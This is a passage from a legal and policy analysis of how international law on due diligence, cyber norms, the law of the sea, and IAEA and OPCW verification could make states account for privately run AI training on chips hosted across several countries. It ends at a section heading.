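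Judge Alvarez wanted a much stricter general rule. In *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez* (1949, p. 44), he wrote that a state is considered to have known, or to have had a duty to know, of harmful acts wherever it has local authorities, and that a state claiming ignorance must prove it. This rule would plainly cover a declared data center, since the site has a town council and a grid company and the government itself has reported it. But Alvarez accepted that the vigilance required of a state depends on its means. He agreed with the outcome of the case, but the Court did not adopt his rule, and its judgment contradicts him on the burden of proof.

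"Ought to have known" can be a mild or a demanding test. Under the mild test, a state is responsible if the warning was already in its files, for example because a cloud provider had reported a suspicious customer to a ministry where nobody read the letter. This is hard to object to, and US export rules already treat a seller who deliberately avoids learning about a buyer as having known. Under the demanding test, a state is responsible if it had no warning because it never required anyone to supply the information. Governments would then need disclosure laws, registers and inspectors, which is a much larger commitment. They have argued for years about a similar commitment on cyberattacks.

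### What governments accept in cyberspace

Much the same problem arises when a criminal attacks a hospital through rented servers abroad, because the state where the servers are located may not know about the attack. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. One of them, norm 13(c), is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts that use information and communications technology. Its wording is close to that of the *Corfu Channel* judgment, but it uses "should" where the judgment states an obligation.

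A later United Nations expert group explained the norm in paragraphs 29 and 30 of its 2021 report. If a state is aware of such an act, or another state notifies it in good faith, it should take reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the activity. If it lacks the capacity, it may seek help from other states or from companies. But the experts did not expect that states "could or should monitor all ICT activities within their territory". They also accepted that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it came from that state's territory, which was the Court's position in 1949.

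The experts put much emphasis on notification. The affected state should notify the state where the activity originates, which should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act took place. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the accusation. For AI computing, an accuser could simply notify the host state of the site, the approximate dates and the suspected size of the run, and the government could not later claim that it had heard nothing. However, the accuser might have to reveal how it found out.

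The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, presents the duty as binding. Rule 6 requires states to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses their territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires them to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts accepted that a state could breach the duty by failing to act against an operation it should have known about, but they rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. These positions come close to the mild test, under which a state may not overlook what an attentive government would notice but need not build a system for watching everything.

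Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence is binding. In 2024 CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in a legal guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, called the duty's status controversial. It listed Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that treat it as a voluntary norm. The United Kingdom is on the list even though it won the *Corfu Channel* case. Israel has said that due diligence seems useful in fields such as environmental law, but that the UN experts made it only the basis of a non-binding norm for cyberspace.

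CCDCOE considers the duty binding on every state, but as an obligation of conduct that does not include a duty of prevention. It names Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands as states that agree the duty is binding. Costa Rica, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland have also published statements that it is binding.

Scholars are divided too. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, starts from the premise that due diligence always needs a specific rule behind it, and reads the UN consensus as showing that due diligence in cyberspace is voluntary. Others argue that states already owe a patchwork of protective duties, which apply online even if states have not agreed on a special cyber rule.

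The latest round of UN talks, which was open to all member states and ended in 2025, did not settle the disagreement. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, the final report recorded diverse views on due diligence and state responsibility. Some participants thought existing law was sufficient, while others, including Russia, China and Iran, wanted a new binding instrument.

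Norm 13(c) covers only internationally wrongful acts, so even if it were binding, it would not apply to most private training runs. The cyber talks are useful to drafters of an AI agreement mainly as evidence of what governments have been willing to promise, which is to investigate when told of a problem but not to monitor everything.

### A duty to be able to know

Monitoring every use of the internet would mean watching a whole population's communications, which would be expensive and would threaten privacy. Monitoring declared AI capacity would be a much smaller task, because the state has already reported the addresses of the buildings and most of the customers are businesses. A state could keep track of who uses these sites without reading anyone's messages, so the main objection from the cyber talks has less force here.

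A promise to investigate achieves little unless someone has kept the records. Suppose the host state is notified in the autumn about a run in the spring. If the cloud provider deletes its logs after 30 days, as the law allows, the government will find little, however hard it tries. A state that wants to investigate seriously after a notification must therefore have required record-keeping long before.

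General law offers some support for such a requirement, since the *Pulp Mills* standard already includes monitoring private operators. A Roma Tre University clinic adds that courts and treaties have gradually turned flexible duties of diligence into definite procedures, most clearly environmental impact assessment. It argues that a state that funds foreign border forces must assess the risks to migrants beforehand, monitor what happens and be able to suspend its support, and that failing to do so may be a breach even if nobody suffers abuse. By analogy, a state with no means of learning who uses its data centers might be in breach before anyone trained a forbidden model. But the clinic was arguing for a particular migration policy, and its conclusions rest on human rights law. A company that hosted an oversized training run would not normally be violating anyone's human rights, so an AI agreement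 would have to create the duty expressly.

A duty of this kind would need a law, a register and inspectors, each of limited use without the others. The law would let the government demand records from operators, cloud providers, resellers and tenants, and would set how long they must keep the records. The register would show who occupied each hall, who owned the chips and who the largest customers were. Without inspectors, it would contain only what companies chose to report. The inspectors would need enough technical training to recognise a false record, and the right to enter a site without waiting for an accusation.

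Small states would object to the cost. Alvarez and the UN experts both make a state's duties depend on its capacity, which seems fair to a poor country whose servers a criminal has hijacked. That limit is less convincing for a government that has licensed large data centers and earns money from them. If limited capacity excused ignorance, customers who wanted secrecy would have a reason to rent chips wherever regulators were weakest. An agreement could instead set the number of inspectors by how much computing a state hosts, and let the state charge the operators for them.

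Governments might also worry that their own records would later be used against them, as Albania's careful watch helped to establish its responsibility. If a ministry had received a log that in hindsight pointed to a forbidden training run, an accuser would say the ministry had known about it. Drafters could reduce this risk by making it a breach to have no register, even if nobody had misused the chips. They could also provide that a state meets its duty of diligence for a suspicious run if it promptly reports the run and makes its inspectors' findings available, even if the tenant has already finished training the model.

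## Which state answers when the building, the cloud company and the customer belong to different countries?

A government can most easily carry out a duty to inspect and keep records when it has power over everyone involved. Suppose instead that a colocation building in state A houses 10,000 chips. A cloud company from state B controls them and rents 4,000 to a tenant, a small company registered in A whose owner and engineers are in state C. State D licensed the export of the chips. All four states have joined an agreement that caps the size of training runs, and each has promised to take reasonable steps to prevent larger ones. The tenant exceeds the cap, and six months later another party to the agreement finds out and asks for an explanation.

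### What each government can do

States have much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. A state may regulate its own companies wherever they do business. But under the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, its officials may not exercise their powers in another country unless a treaty or custom permits it. Without that permission, B's police cannot search the building in A, and A's police cannot collect logs from an office in B.

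State A can send inspectors into the building, question the colocation operator, seize machines and cut the power. It has the meter readings and the tenant's registered name. It can also question the tenant's local director, but the director may be a lawyer who has never seen the code. If A had no inspectors and no law on record-keeping, other parties could accuse it of failing to exercise due diligence.

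State B can order the cloud company to produce the tenant's account, billing records and usage logs, including those for sites outside B. From these, B could learn who paid and for how many chip-hours. Under the attribution tests, an ordinary commercial rental would not be B's own act, so B could be held responsible only if its promise covered what its companies do abroad.

State C has power over the owner and the engineers, who probably have the code and the finished model. It could learn the most about the run, but it would also have the most to hide if one of its ministries had ordered it. The run would then be C's own act. If nobody in government was involved, the accuser would have to show that C had promised to supervise its companies' computing abroad.

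State D knows what the exporter said about the buyer, the destination and the intended use. It can put conditions on the licence, refuse to license further chips, and punish companies under its jurisdiction that broke the conditions. It cannot inspect the site without A's consent. Licensing a sale for a lawful purpose breaches no obligation, so D would be hard to hold responsible unless it had ignored a warning or promised to check how buyers used the chips.

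### Lessons from mining and fishing

The law of the sea has dealt with similar problems. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island state that hoped to sponsor a private mining company, persuaded the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, to ask what a state would owe if a company it sponsored caused damage. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

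A private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. If the company is registered in one state but controlled by another state or its nationals, both states must sponsor it (paragraph 77). Under a similar rule for computing, A and C would both have to approve the tenant before it rented thousands of chips, so its owner could not avoid the rule by using a local subsidiary. Sponsorship suits seabed mining, which has only a few dozen contracts, but cloud companies sign up customers every day. An AI agreement could limit the requirement to the largest tenants.

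A sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its company obeys the rules. The Chamber read this as an obligation of conduct, not of result (paragraph 110), so drafters who want a guarantee should not rely on the word "ensure". The Chamber also held that a state must pass laws and take administrative measures. A contract with the company is not enough, and other states may never see it. So State A could not meet its duty by writing confidential conditions into the data center's land lease.

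Sponsoring states also have direct obligations, such as assisting the Seabed Authority. A state that breaches one of these cannot escape liability by showing that it supervised the company properly (paragraph 207). An AI agreement could also make filing declarations and requiring customer records direct obligations of the state.

If a mining company causes damage, the state sponsoring it is liable only if the state failed in its own duty and the claimant proves that this failure led to the damage. The Chamber ruled out strict liability. It acknowledged that nobody covers the remaining damage if the company cannot pay in full and the state did everything required of it. Some governments had argued that the state should cover it, but the Chamber disagreed and suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund.

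The same gap would appear if somebody used the tenant's model to disable a hospital network in a fifth country. The tenant may have few assets, and A may have inspected the site properly. A levy on large data centers could pay for a compensation fund, but that would do little for an agreement meant to prevent such models from being built. If a party discovered the model before anybody misused it, there would be no damage to compensate, though a state that had failed in its duty would still be responsible.

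The Chamber refused to give developing states lighter general duties, though some specific duties may vary with a state's capabilities. It reasoned that companies would otherwise register in those states to escape strict rules, creating sponsoring states "of convenience" (paragraph 159). This reasoning counts against excusing A for having few inspectors.

Fishing is closer to rented computing in one respect, because a vessel from one state may fish in waters where another state has special rights. Seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a flag state, the state where a vessel is registered, must do when the vessel fishes illegally in their waters. ITLOS (2015) held that the coastal state has the primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing there, but that other states still have obligations (paragraphs 106 and 108). The flag state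 must do its utmost to stop its vessels from fishing illegally. If the coastal state reports a vessel, the flag state must investigate, act if appropriate, and tell the coastal state what it did.

For the run in state A, this would give A the main responsibility. Once A reported the run to B and C, they would have to investigate and tell A what they had done, but they would not have to hand over the logs. The flag state's duty does not depend on how often its vessels offend, so B could be in breach after a single oversized run if it had no rules for its cloud companies. ITLOS also requires penalties that deprive offenders of what they gained. A fine would not do this for a training run, because the customer would still have the model. C might have to make the customer delete it.

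The comparison is weakest on who the flag state is. A ship has a registry and a flag, and its flag state must make sure that it is properly marked. A training run has no registry or flag, so B and C could each say that the other is the flag state. When the European Union manages fishing on behalf of a vessel's flag state, a coastal state may ask the EU and its member states which of them is responsible, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015). If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable, so the coastal state can claim the full amount from any of them. The law of the sea treaty expressly provides for this, and an AI agreement could do the same for host and home states.

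### When one state helps another to break the rules

Suppose a ministry in C ordered the run. Under Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. A would be responsible if its officials had known of C's order and connected extra power to the building so that the run could finish. The help need not have been essential. Libya made a similar accusation against Britain in 1986, complaining that it had let American aircraft use its bases to bomb Tripoli and Benghazi. Britain replied that it had assisted a lawful act of self-defence.

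Article 16 does not apply if the tenant acted on its own, because A has then not assisted a wrongful act by a state. It would not normally cover the cloud company's help either, since the help must come from a state. It also does not clearly cover a government that merely failed to intervene. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice said that complicity always requires some positive action, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing. If A had never joined the agreement, exceeding the cap would not be wrongful for A, so it could knowingly host C's run without breaching Article 16. Members would need some other way to deal with non-member host states, such as refusing to export chips to them.

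### When several states contribute to one harm

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes rules for harm that several states cause together. Each state must have breached an obligation of its own and contributed to a single injury that cannot be divided. The victim may then claim full reparation from any state whose contribution was more than negligible. A state that pays in full may recover from the others.

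If the tenant's model disabled the hospital network, state A might have failed to inspect, state B might have ignored its cloud company's warnings, and state C might have failed to supervise the owner. The victim could claim from whichever state was easiest to pursue, without first working out each state's share of the responsibility.

Shared responsibility would also stop A and B from using each other's failures as an excuse. If A could have cut the power and B could have ordered the company to close the account, either could argue that its own failure made no difference because the other could have stopped the run. Nollkaemper and colleagues discuss a boat that left for Italy in 2011 with 72 people aboard and drifted for 16 days, leaving 11 survivors. Italy and Malta both had boats in the area and received distress signals. Under the proposed test, each state's failure was enough to produce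 the deaths, so neither could use the other's failure as an excuse.

National courts have sometimes divided responsibility by probability instead. Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica did not let some 350 men stay in their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed the men. A district court held the Netherlands fully responsible. The appeal court reduced this to 30%, its estimate of the men's chance of surviving if the peacekeepers had acted lawfully, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 10%. Those rulings applied Dutch law, and Nollkaemper and colleagues say that international law has no equivalent. If a tribunal adopted this method, A might owe very little for failing to inspect a site where inspectors would probably have missed the run.

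The proposal does not apply when a run breaches the cap but harms nobody, because it excludes injury that consists only of the breach itself. Each state's responsibility would then have to be established separately. The proposal also treats a state as knowingly assisting another if it "should have known" the circumstances, although the text of Article 16 requires knowledge. It relies partly on *Corfu Channel*, which was not about assistance. Nollkaemper and colleagues say that they do not separate existing law from new development, so a tribunal could reject this standard as a proposal rather than existing law. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel (2020)*, a reply in the same journal, argues that the principles make matters more complicated. Chimni, in *The Articles on State Responsibility and the Guiding Principles of Shared Responsibility*, objects instead that the drafters never challenged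 the 2001 articles on which they built.

### Getting records across a border

Whatever its legal duty, A needs the cloud company's records to explain the run. It usually requests mutual legal assistance, in which its justice ministry asks B's to obtain evidence for a criminal case. This can take months, and B may refuse if the conduct is not a crime in both countries.

The United States has created a faster channel for obtaining data stored abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The Act also lets the US government make agreements that allow foreign governments to send orders directly to American providers. The first two, with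 the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024.

If B were the United States and A had such an agreement, A could order the company to produce the tenant's records without going through an American court. But the order must concern a serious crime, which the British agreement defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so A would have to make exceeding the cap a crime of that seriousness. The order must also name a specific person or account, so A could not ask for every large customer's records at the site. And the Act forbids a foreign government from issuing an order to obtain information for a third government, which A would want to do if it had to convince the other parties.

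Some records may be easier to get. US law generally does not stop a provider from voluntarily giving a foreign government billing records and similar data, as opposed to the contents of communications. A could require the company to share this data as a condition of operating there.

Other countries' laws could still prevent disclosure. Under Article 48 of the European Union's data protection regulation, a foreign court order does not by itself justify handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it, though other legal grounds may exist. Many usage logs for a training run contain little personal data, but they may name the engineers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If C had such a law, a disclosure clause in the rental contract would not be enough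 to obtain records kept in C. Inspectors would need copies held elsewhere or a promise from C, in the agreement, to approve their requests.

### Three ways to allocate the duty

An agreement could require the host state, the cloud company's home state or the customer's home state to explain the computing. Giving the duty to the host state avoids double counting, because each chip is in only one country at a time. But the host state cannot compel anyone abroad to hand over the records it needs, and it would see only its own share of a training run if the customer copied the partly trained model from one country to the next.

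If the duty fell on the cloud company's home state, that state could add up the computing that a customer rented from the company in every country. It would miss a computing run if the customer split the work among four companies from four different countries, or brought its own machines to a colocation building. Resale could also cause double counting, because the company that owns the chips and the reseller that rents them out might each report the same hours to a different government.

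The tenant's home state, C, could in principle add up all the computing the tenant uses, whichever company supplied it. However, C has no inspectors at the sites and would have to trust its own companies' reports. C's government might also have ordered the run itself. Because the tenant is registered in A but its owners are in C, each state could call it the other's company, or both could report it.

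Giving all three states the same duty would close some of these gaps but count the same chips more than once. A would declare 10,000 chips, B the same 10,000, and C the 4,000 its company rented, for a declared total of 24,000. If nobody could explain what 500 of the chips had been used for, those 500 would be 5% of the real capacity but only about 2% of the declared total.

A combined rule would therefore have to divide the duties among the states. A would count the chips and be responsible for the site. B would require its cloud companies to keep records for every country where they operate, and to hand them over with the same site and chip numbers that A had declared. C would identify the tenant's real owner and report the tenant's computing abroad, and D could supply export records to check A's count. A joint inspectorate would have to add up each customer's use across all host states,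 because no single government could be relied on to do so. If C were not a member, A would have to obtain ownership details and consent to disclosure from the tenant before the rental began, or refuse the rental.

Even then, A could meet all its obligations and still look guilty because B's company had lost its logs. The agreement would need to set deadlines for each state's reply and count a missing answer against the state that should have given it.

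## How have earlier treaties made states account for private industry?

Two international inspectorates already ask governments to account for what private companies do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects civilian chemical plants as well as what remains of weapons programmes. Companies own many of the plants they inspect, but the state must collect the companies' figures, report them and answer the inspectorates' questions about them.

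### How states account for nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1972 model for these agreements. Under the model's first paragraph, the state accepts checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, with no exception for privately owned material.

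Paragraph 7 requires the state to run its own system of accounting for this material. According to an IAEA article on these systems, the committee that drafted the model wanted a national organization in each country to lay the foundations for international safeguards. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) adds that even a state with hardly any nuclear material must have a working system.

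Nuclear material accounting works by zones, called material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Suppose a private fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium in one of these zones, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and measures 5 kg in its waste. Its books then show 1,015 kg. If staff count the uranium and find 1,012 kg, the missing 3 kg is called "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal because scales are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, and the plant also has to estimate its measurement error. An error of up to 4 kg could explain the 3 kg gap, but if the error is at most 1 kg, somebody has to explain the gap.

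The company would normally keep the records behind these figures, and the state must ensure that they are kept for at least five years. The state reports changes in the inventory within 30 days of the end of each month, and the result of each count within 30 days. If it believes that the amount missing may exceed an agreed limit, it must report this without delay. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, then weigh and sample the material themselves.

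When the IAEA decides how often to inspect, it considers how independent the plants' operators are of the state's accounting system (paragraph 81). Private ownership may therefore help a state, because a company and a ministry would have to collude to falsify the figures.

IAEA inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they need not establish where missing material went or prove that a state is building a bomb. If the IAEA's board finds that inspectors cannot verify that nothing was diverted, it may report the state to the UN Security Council (paragraph 19), though it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. In principle, a state could be reported because a private company had kept poor records. Under general international law, by contrast, an accuser would have to show that the company acted for the state or that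 the state had been negligent.

Paragraph 91 of the model agreement also makes the exporting state responsible for a shipment until the importing state takes over, which happens no later than when the material arrives. A country that the shipment only crosses is not responsible for it. The exporter normally gives two weeks' notice of larger transfers, the same period that the MIRI draft treaty sets for moving AI chips. This approach works for chips that move between countries, but the nuclear rules have no equivalent for a foreign customer renting a chip that stays where it is.

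IAEA safeguards give companies some protection for trade secrets. If a plant has a commercially sensitive process, the state can ask the IAEA to treat the process as a separate zone, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out. The state can also keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. A data center could seal off a tenant's hall in a similar way, but measuring the electricity going in and the data coming out would reveal much less than weighing uranium does.

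### The weaker duty for private research

The 1972 rules concentrated on declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also describe nuclear work that involves no nuclear material, such as research on enriching uranium. At the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, and another twelve had signed it but not brought it into force.

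Under Article 2 of the Additional Protocol, a state's duty to report research depends on how the state is involved. Under Article 2.a(i), the state must declare research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" it, wherever the research takes place. Under Article 2.b(i), it must make "every reasonable effort" to report other research, but only if that research takes place inside the country and concerns enrichment, reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, or certain kinds of radioactive waste. A private laboratory working on a new reactor without nuclear material would not appear in the state's declaration.

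In its summary, the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* calls the first group "government-controlled" research, but the article's wording is broader. A private laboratory that needed a specific government permit for its research would seem to belong to the first group, even if it received no public money.

The distinction exists because a government has files on research it pays for but may have no legal power to make a private laboratory describe its work. A state could still have complied with Article 2.b(i) if it asked every relevant company and some refused, but having tried would not excuse its failure to declare a project it had funded.

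However, the weaker duty covers only a small part of the nuclear industry. Companies' uranium and plutonium remain subject to the full accounting rules. States must also declare every place where anyone makes certain sensitive equipment, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and making "every reasonable effort" to do so is not enough. If an AI agreement applied the weaker duty to all private computing, that duty would cover about 80% of the large clusters that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues tracked.

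Under Article 2.c, the IAEA may ask a state to expand on or clarify anything it has declared. It may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a question or an inconsistency. It must normally let the state respond before it asks to visit the site, and may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance. If the response does not settle the matter, inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, look around and take environmental samples. If the state cannot give them access to a private laboratory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

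If the IAEA suspects that work near a nuclear site is connected to the site, the state must also make every reasonable effort, on request, to say who is doing the work and what it involves. This is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to asking a state who its data centers' tenants are.

### Civilian chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, applies to an industry that often makes dangerous and ordinary products with the same equipment. Article VI allows parties to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but requires each state to ensure that nobody on its territory makes or uses them for anything else. Paragraph 8 of the article requires yearly declarations (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026).

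Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the Convention forbids to states, to make this a crime, and to designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW. The criminal law must also cover the state's citizens abroad, but the article does not extend this requirement to its companies abroad. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a state would have to prosecute its citizens who trained a forbidden model in another country, but perhaps not the firm that employed them.

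Australia's implementing law (Australian Government, 1994) requires some plants to get a permit and others to notify the authorities. Certain facilities must keep records, and an official may seek information for Australia's declarations or for consultations. Without such powers, a state that promised to declare its industry might be unable to make companies supply the information.

The Chemical Weapons Convention groups the chemicals it regulates most closely into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve and blister agents, have the tightest controls because they have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. States must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals.

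At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors visited 200 of these that year, or about 4%, compared with 241 annually before the pandemic. At the 2024 pace, they would visit the average facility once every 25 years, though they visited Schedule 1 facilities far more often than the rest.

The inspections found nothing that the OPCW classed as an uncertainty, but eleven raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 of the 200 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state provide further information in its declarations. Three of the plants turned out not to be open to inspection because of errors in the declarations. Of the 102 states that filed declarations on the previous year's activities, 76 met the deadline. These figures suggest that the system mostly works but that honest errors are common, even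 though the Convention has been in force since 1997.

#### Asking another state to explain

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council. The other state has ten days to provide enough information to answer the doubt. If the answer is inadequate, the first state can ask for a group of experts to look into the matter, or request a challenge inspection, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

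A procedure for asking questions does not guarantee answers. Since 2014, OPCW staff have raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, and by the end of 2024 they had resolved seven. Their questions did lead Syria to amend the declaration 20 times and admit to a production facility and four research facilities that it had left out. The programme was the government's own, so the officials who were asked could have known the answers, whereas a government asked about a private tenant may have to investigate first.

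#### When two states report different figures

The Convention also allows declarations to be cross-checked, because the importing and exporting states both declare their trade in scheduled chemicals. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* explains that a "transfer discrepancy" occurs when the two states report different totals for the same chemical in the same year.

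Most of the larger transfers fail this check. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between parties, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 (70%), involving 89 states. Discrepancies can have innocent causes. The exporter and importer may count a cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January towards different years, and a customs office may record a mixture under another name. Member states have tried to harmonize their reporting, as the WTO notes, and the OPCW added further guidance on resolving discrepancies to its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022). Discrepancies are still so common that one by itself is hardly evidence of cheating, and a cheater could hope to go unnoticed among them.

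The results for Schedule 1 are much better. States declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. These transfers are few, and governments report them one at a time.

If an AI agreement required both the state hosting the chips and the cloud company's home state to report the same rentals, their yearly totals would probably disagree as often as the figures for bulk chemicals do. Rental totals could differ for even more reasons, since one company might count reserved hours and another the hours customers used. A more promising approach would be for both states to give notice of each very large run before it starts, as states do for nerve agents.

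### Material that states could not explain

#### NUMEC

In 1965 the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for over 200 pounds (about 90 kg) of weapons-grade uranium. The government had a very strong claim to know where it was. According to *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials*, a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, the uranium that NUMEC held belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also licensed the company.

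Some people suspected that the company had diverted the uranium to Israel's weapons programme. The auditors reviewed the affair again in 1978, but this only highlighted the mystery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, reports that numerous government investigations produced no hard evidence of diversion. She suggests that the only way to find out may be to dig up the company's old waste dump, since the uranium might have been thrown away with the rubbish.

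No treaty obliged the United States to explain the loss to other countries, because it happened three years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. In August 1977, two US agencies published figures for missing nuclear material that differed from those they had formally given Congress and its auditors, according to GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978). The agencies said they had mainly been refining and expanding their data. That may well have been true, but a foreign rival would have had reason to doubt it.

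#### Tokai

The plant at Tokai in Japan extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It was run by a government-funded corporation that was semi-private at most, and IAEA inspectors had been visiting since 1977. On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that, since opening, the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. The ministry reported this to the IAEA and denied that anybody had removed plutonium illicitly, according to *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (The Japan Times, 2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in total, and the missing amount would have been enough for 25 bombs, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

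On 1 April the ministry reduced the gap to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the earlier figure (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). Dawn estimated that this was still enough for seven bombs. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. It expected the corrected amounts to match its own independent data and was helping the operators improve their measurements, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA and Japan had also agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste already in the plant's tanks, so inspectors could check what the plant had done years earlier.

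Missing material had turned up at Tokai once before. In May 1994, Japanese officials admitted that 154 pounds (70 kg) of missing plutonium had collected as dust on the fuel production line, inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) in Nuclear Monitor, a newsletter for anti-nuclear campaigners. The article quotes a spokesman for the operator saying that nobody had expected so much to get stuck there.

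The 59 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Tokai is about 0.8% of what should have come out of the plant. An equally small gap in accounting for the computing at a ten-megawatt data center could still hide a run that the MIRI draft forbids. Tokai had this gap even though it had inspectors for 26 years and its operators were measuring a material that stays where it is stored.

#### The Malaysian centrifuge factory

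Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, also ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, a ship bound for Libya was found carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE). Malaysia learned of this from other governments when CIA and MI6 officers visited the head of the police Special Branch on 10 November, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (20 February 2004).

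Within those few months, much of the trade could be reconstructed. A Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, had ordered 14 components from SCOPE, according to a Malaysian newspaper report cited by Business Recorder. SCOPE's parent company said it had sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003 (summarized in OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*). The network had also arranged to supply hundreds of tonnes of aluminium for centrifuge parts to be made in Malaysia and Switzerland, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010).

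SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had not known where they would end up, Dawn reported. Its manager said the customer had described them as parts for the oil and gas industry. In Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*, the prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, called the parts "generic" and said they had many non-nuclear uses. He said he had told the police to investigate "without fear or favour" and that they were working with the IAEA. Abdullah's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. A relative's shareholding does not make a company's conduct the state's own, but it could easily make other governments doubt the state's explanation.

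Malaysia's safeguards agreement was not much help, because it covers nuclear material and SCOPE's factory worked with aluminium. The Additional Protocol might have made a difference, since it requires states to declare the makers of listed centrifuge parts and to report exports of listed equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it. This would have depended on whether SCOPE's parts were on the lists and whether the company told the government about them. A report would also have named Dubai as the destination, not Libya. Malaysia signed the Additional Protocol in November 2005 but had still not brought it into force at the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Singapore brought its own into force in 2008.

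A customer who rents chips through a reseller could tell the cloud provider an equally plausible story. Malaysia could at least start from parts, found on a ship, that experts could identify. A host state asked about a training run would have no such object unless someone obtained a copy of the model.

### What carries over to computing

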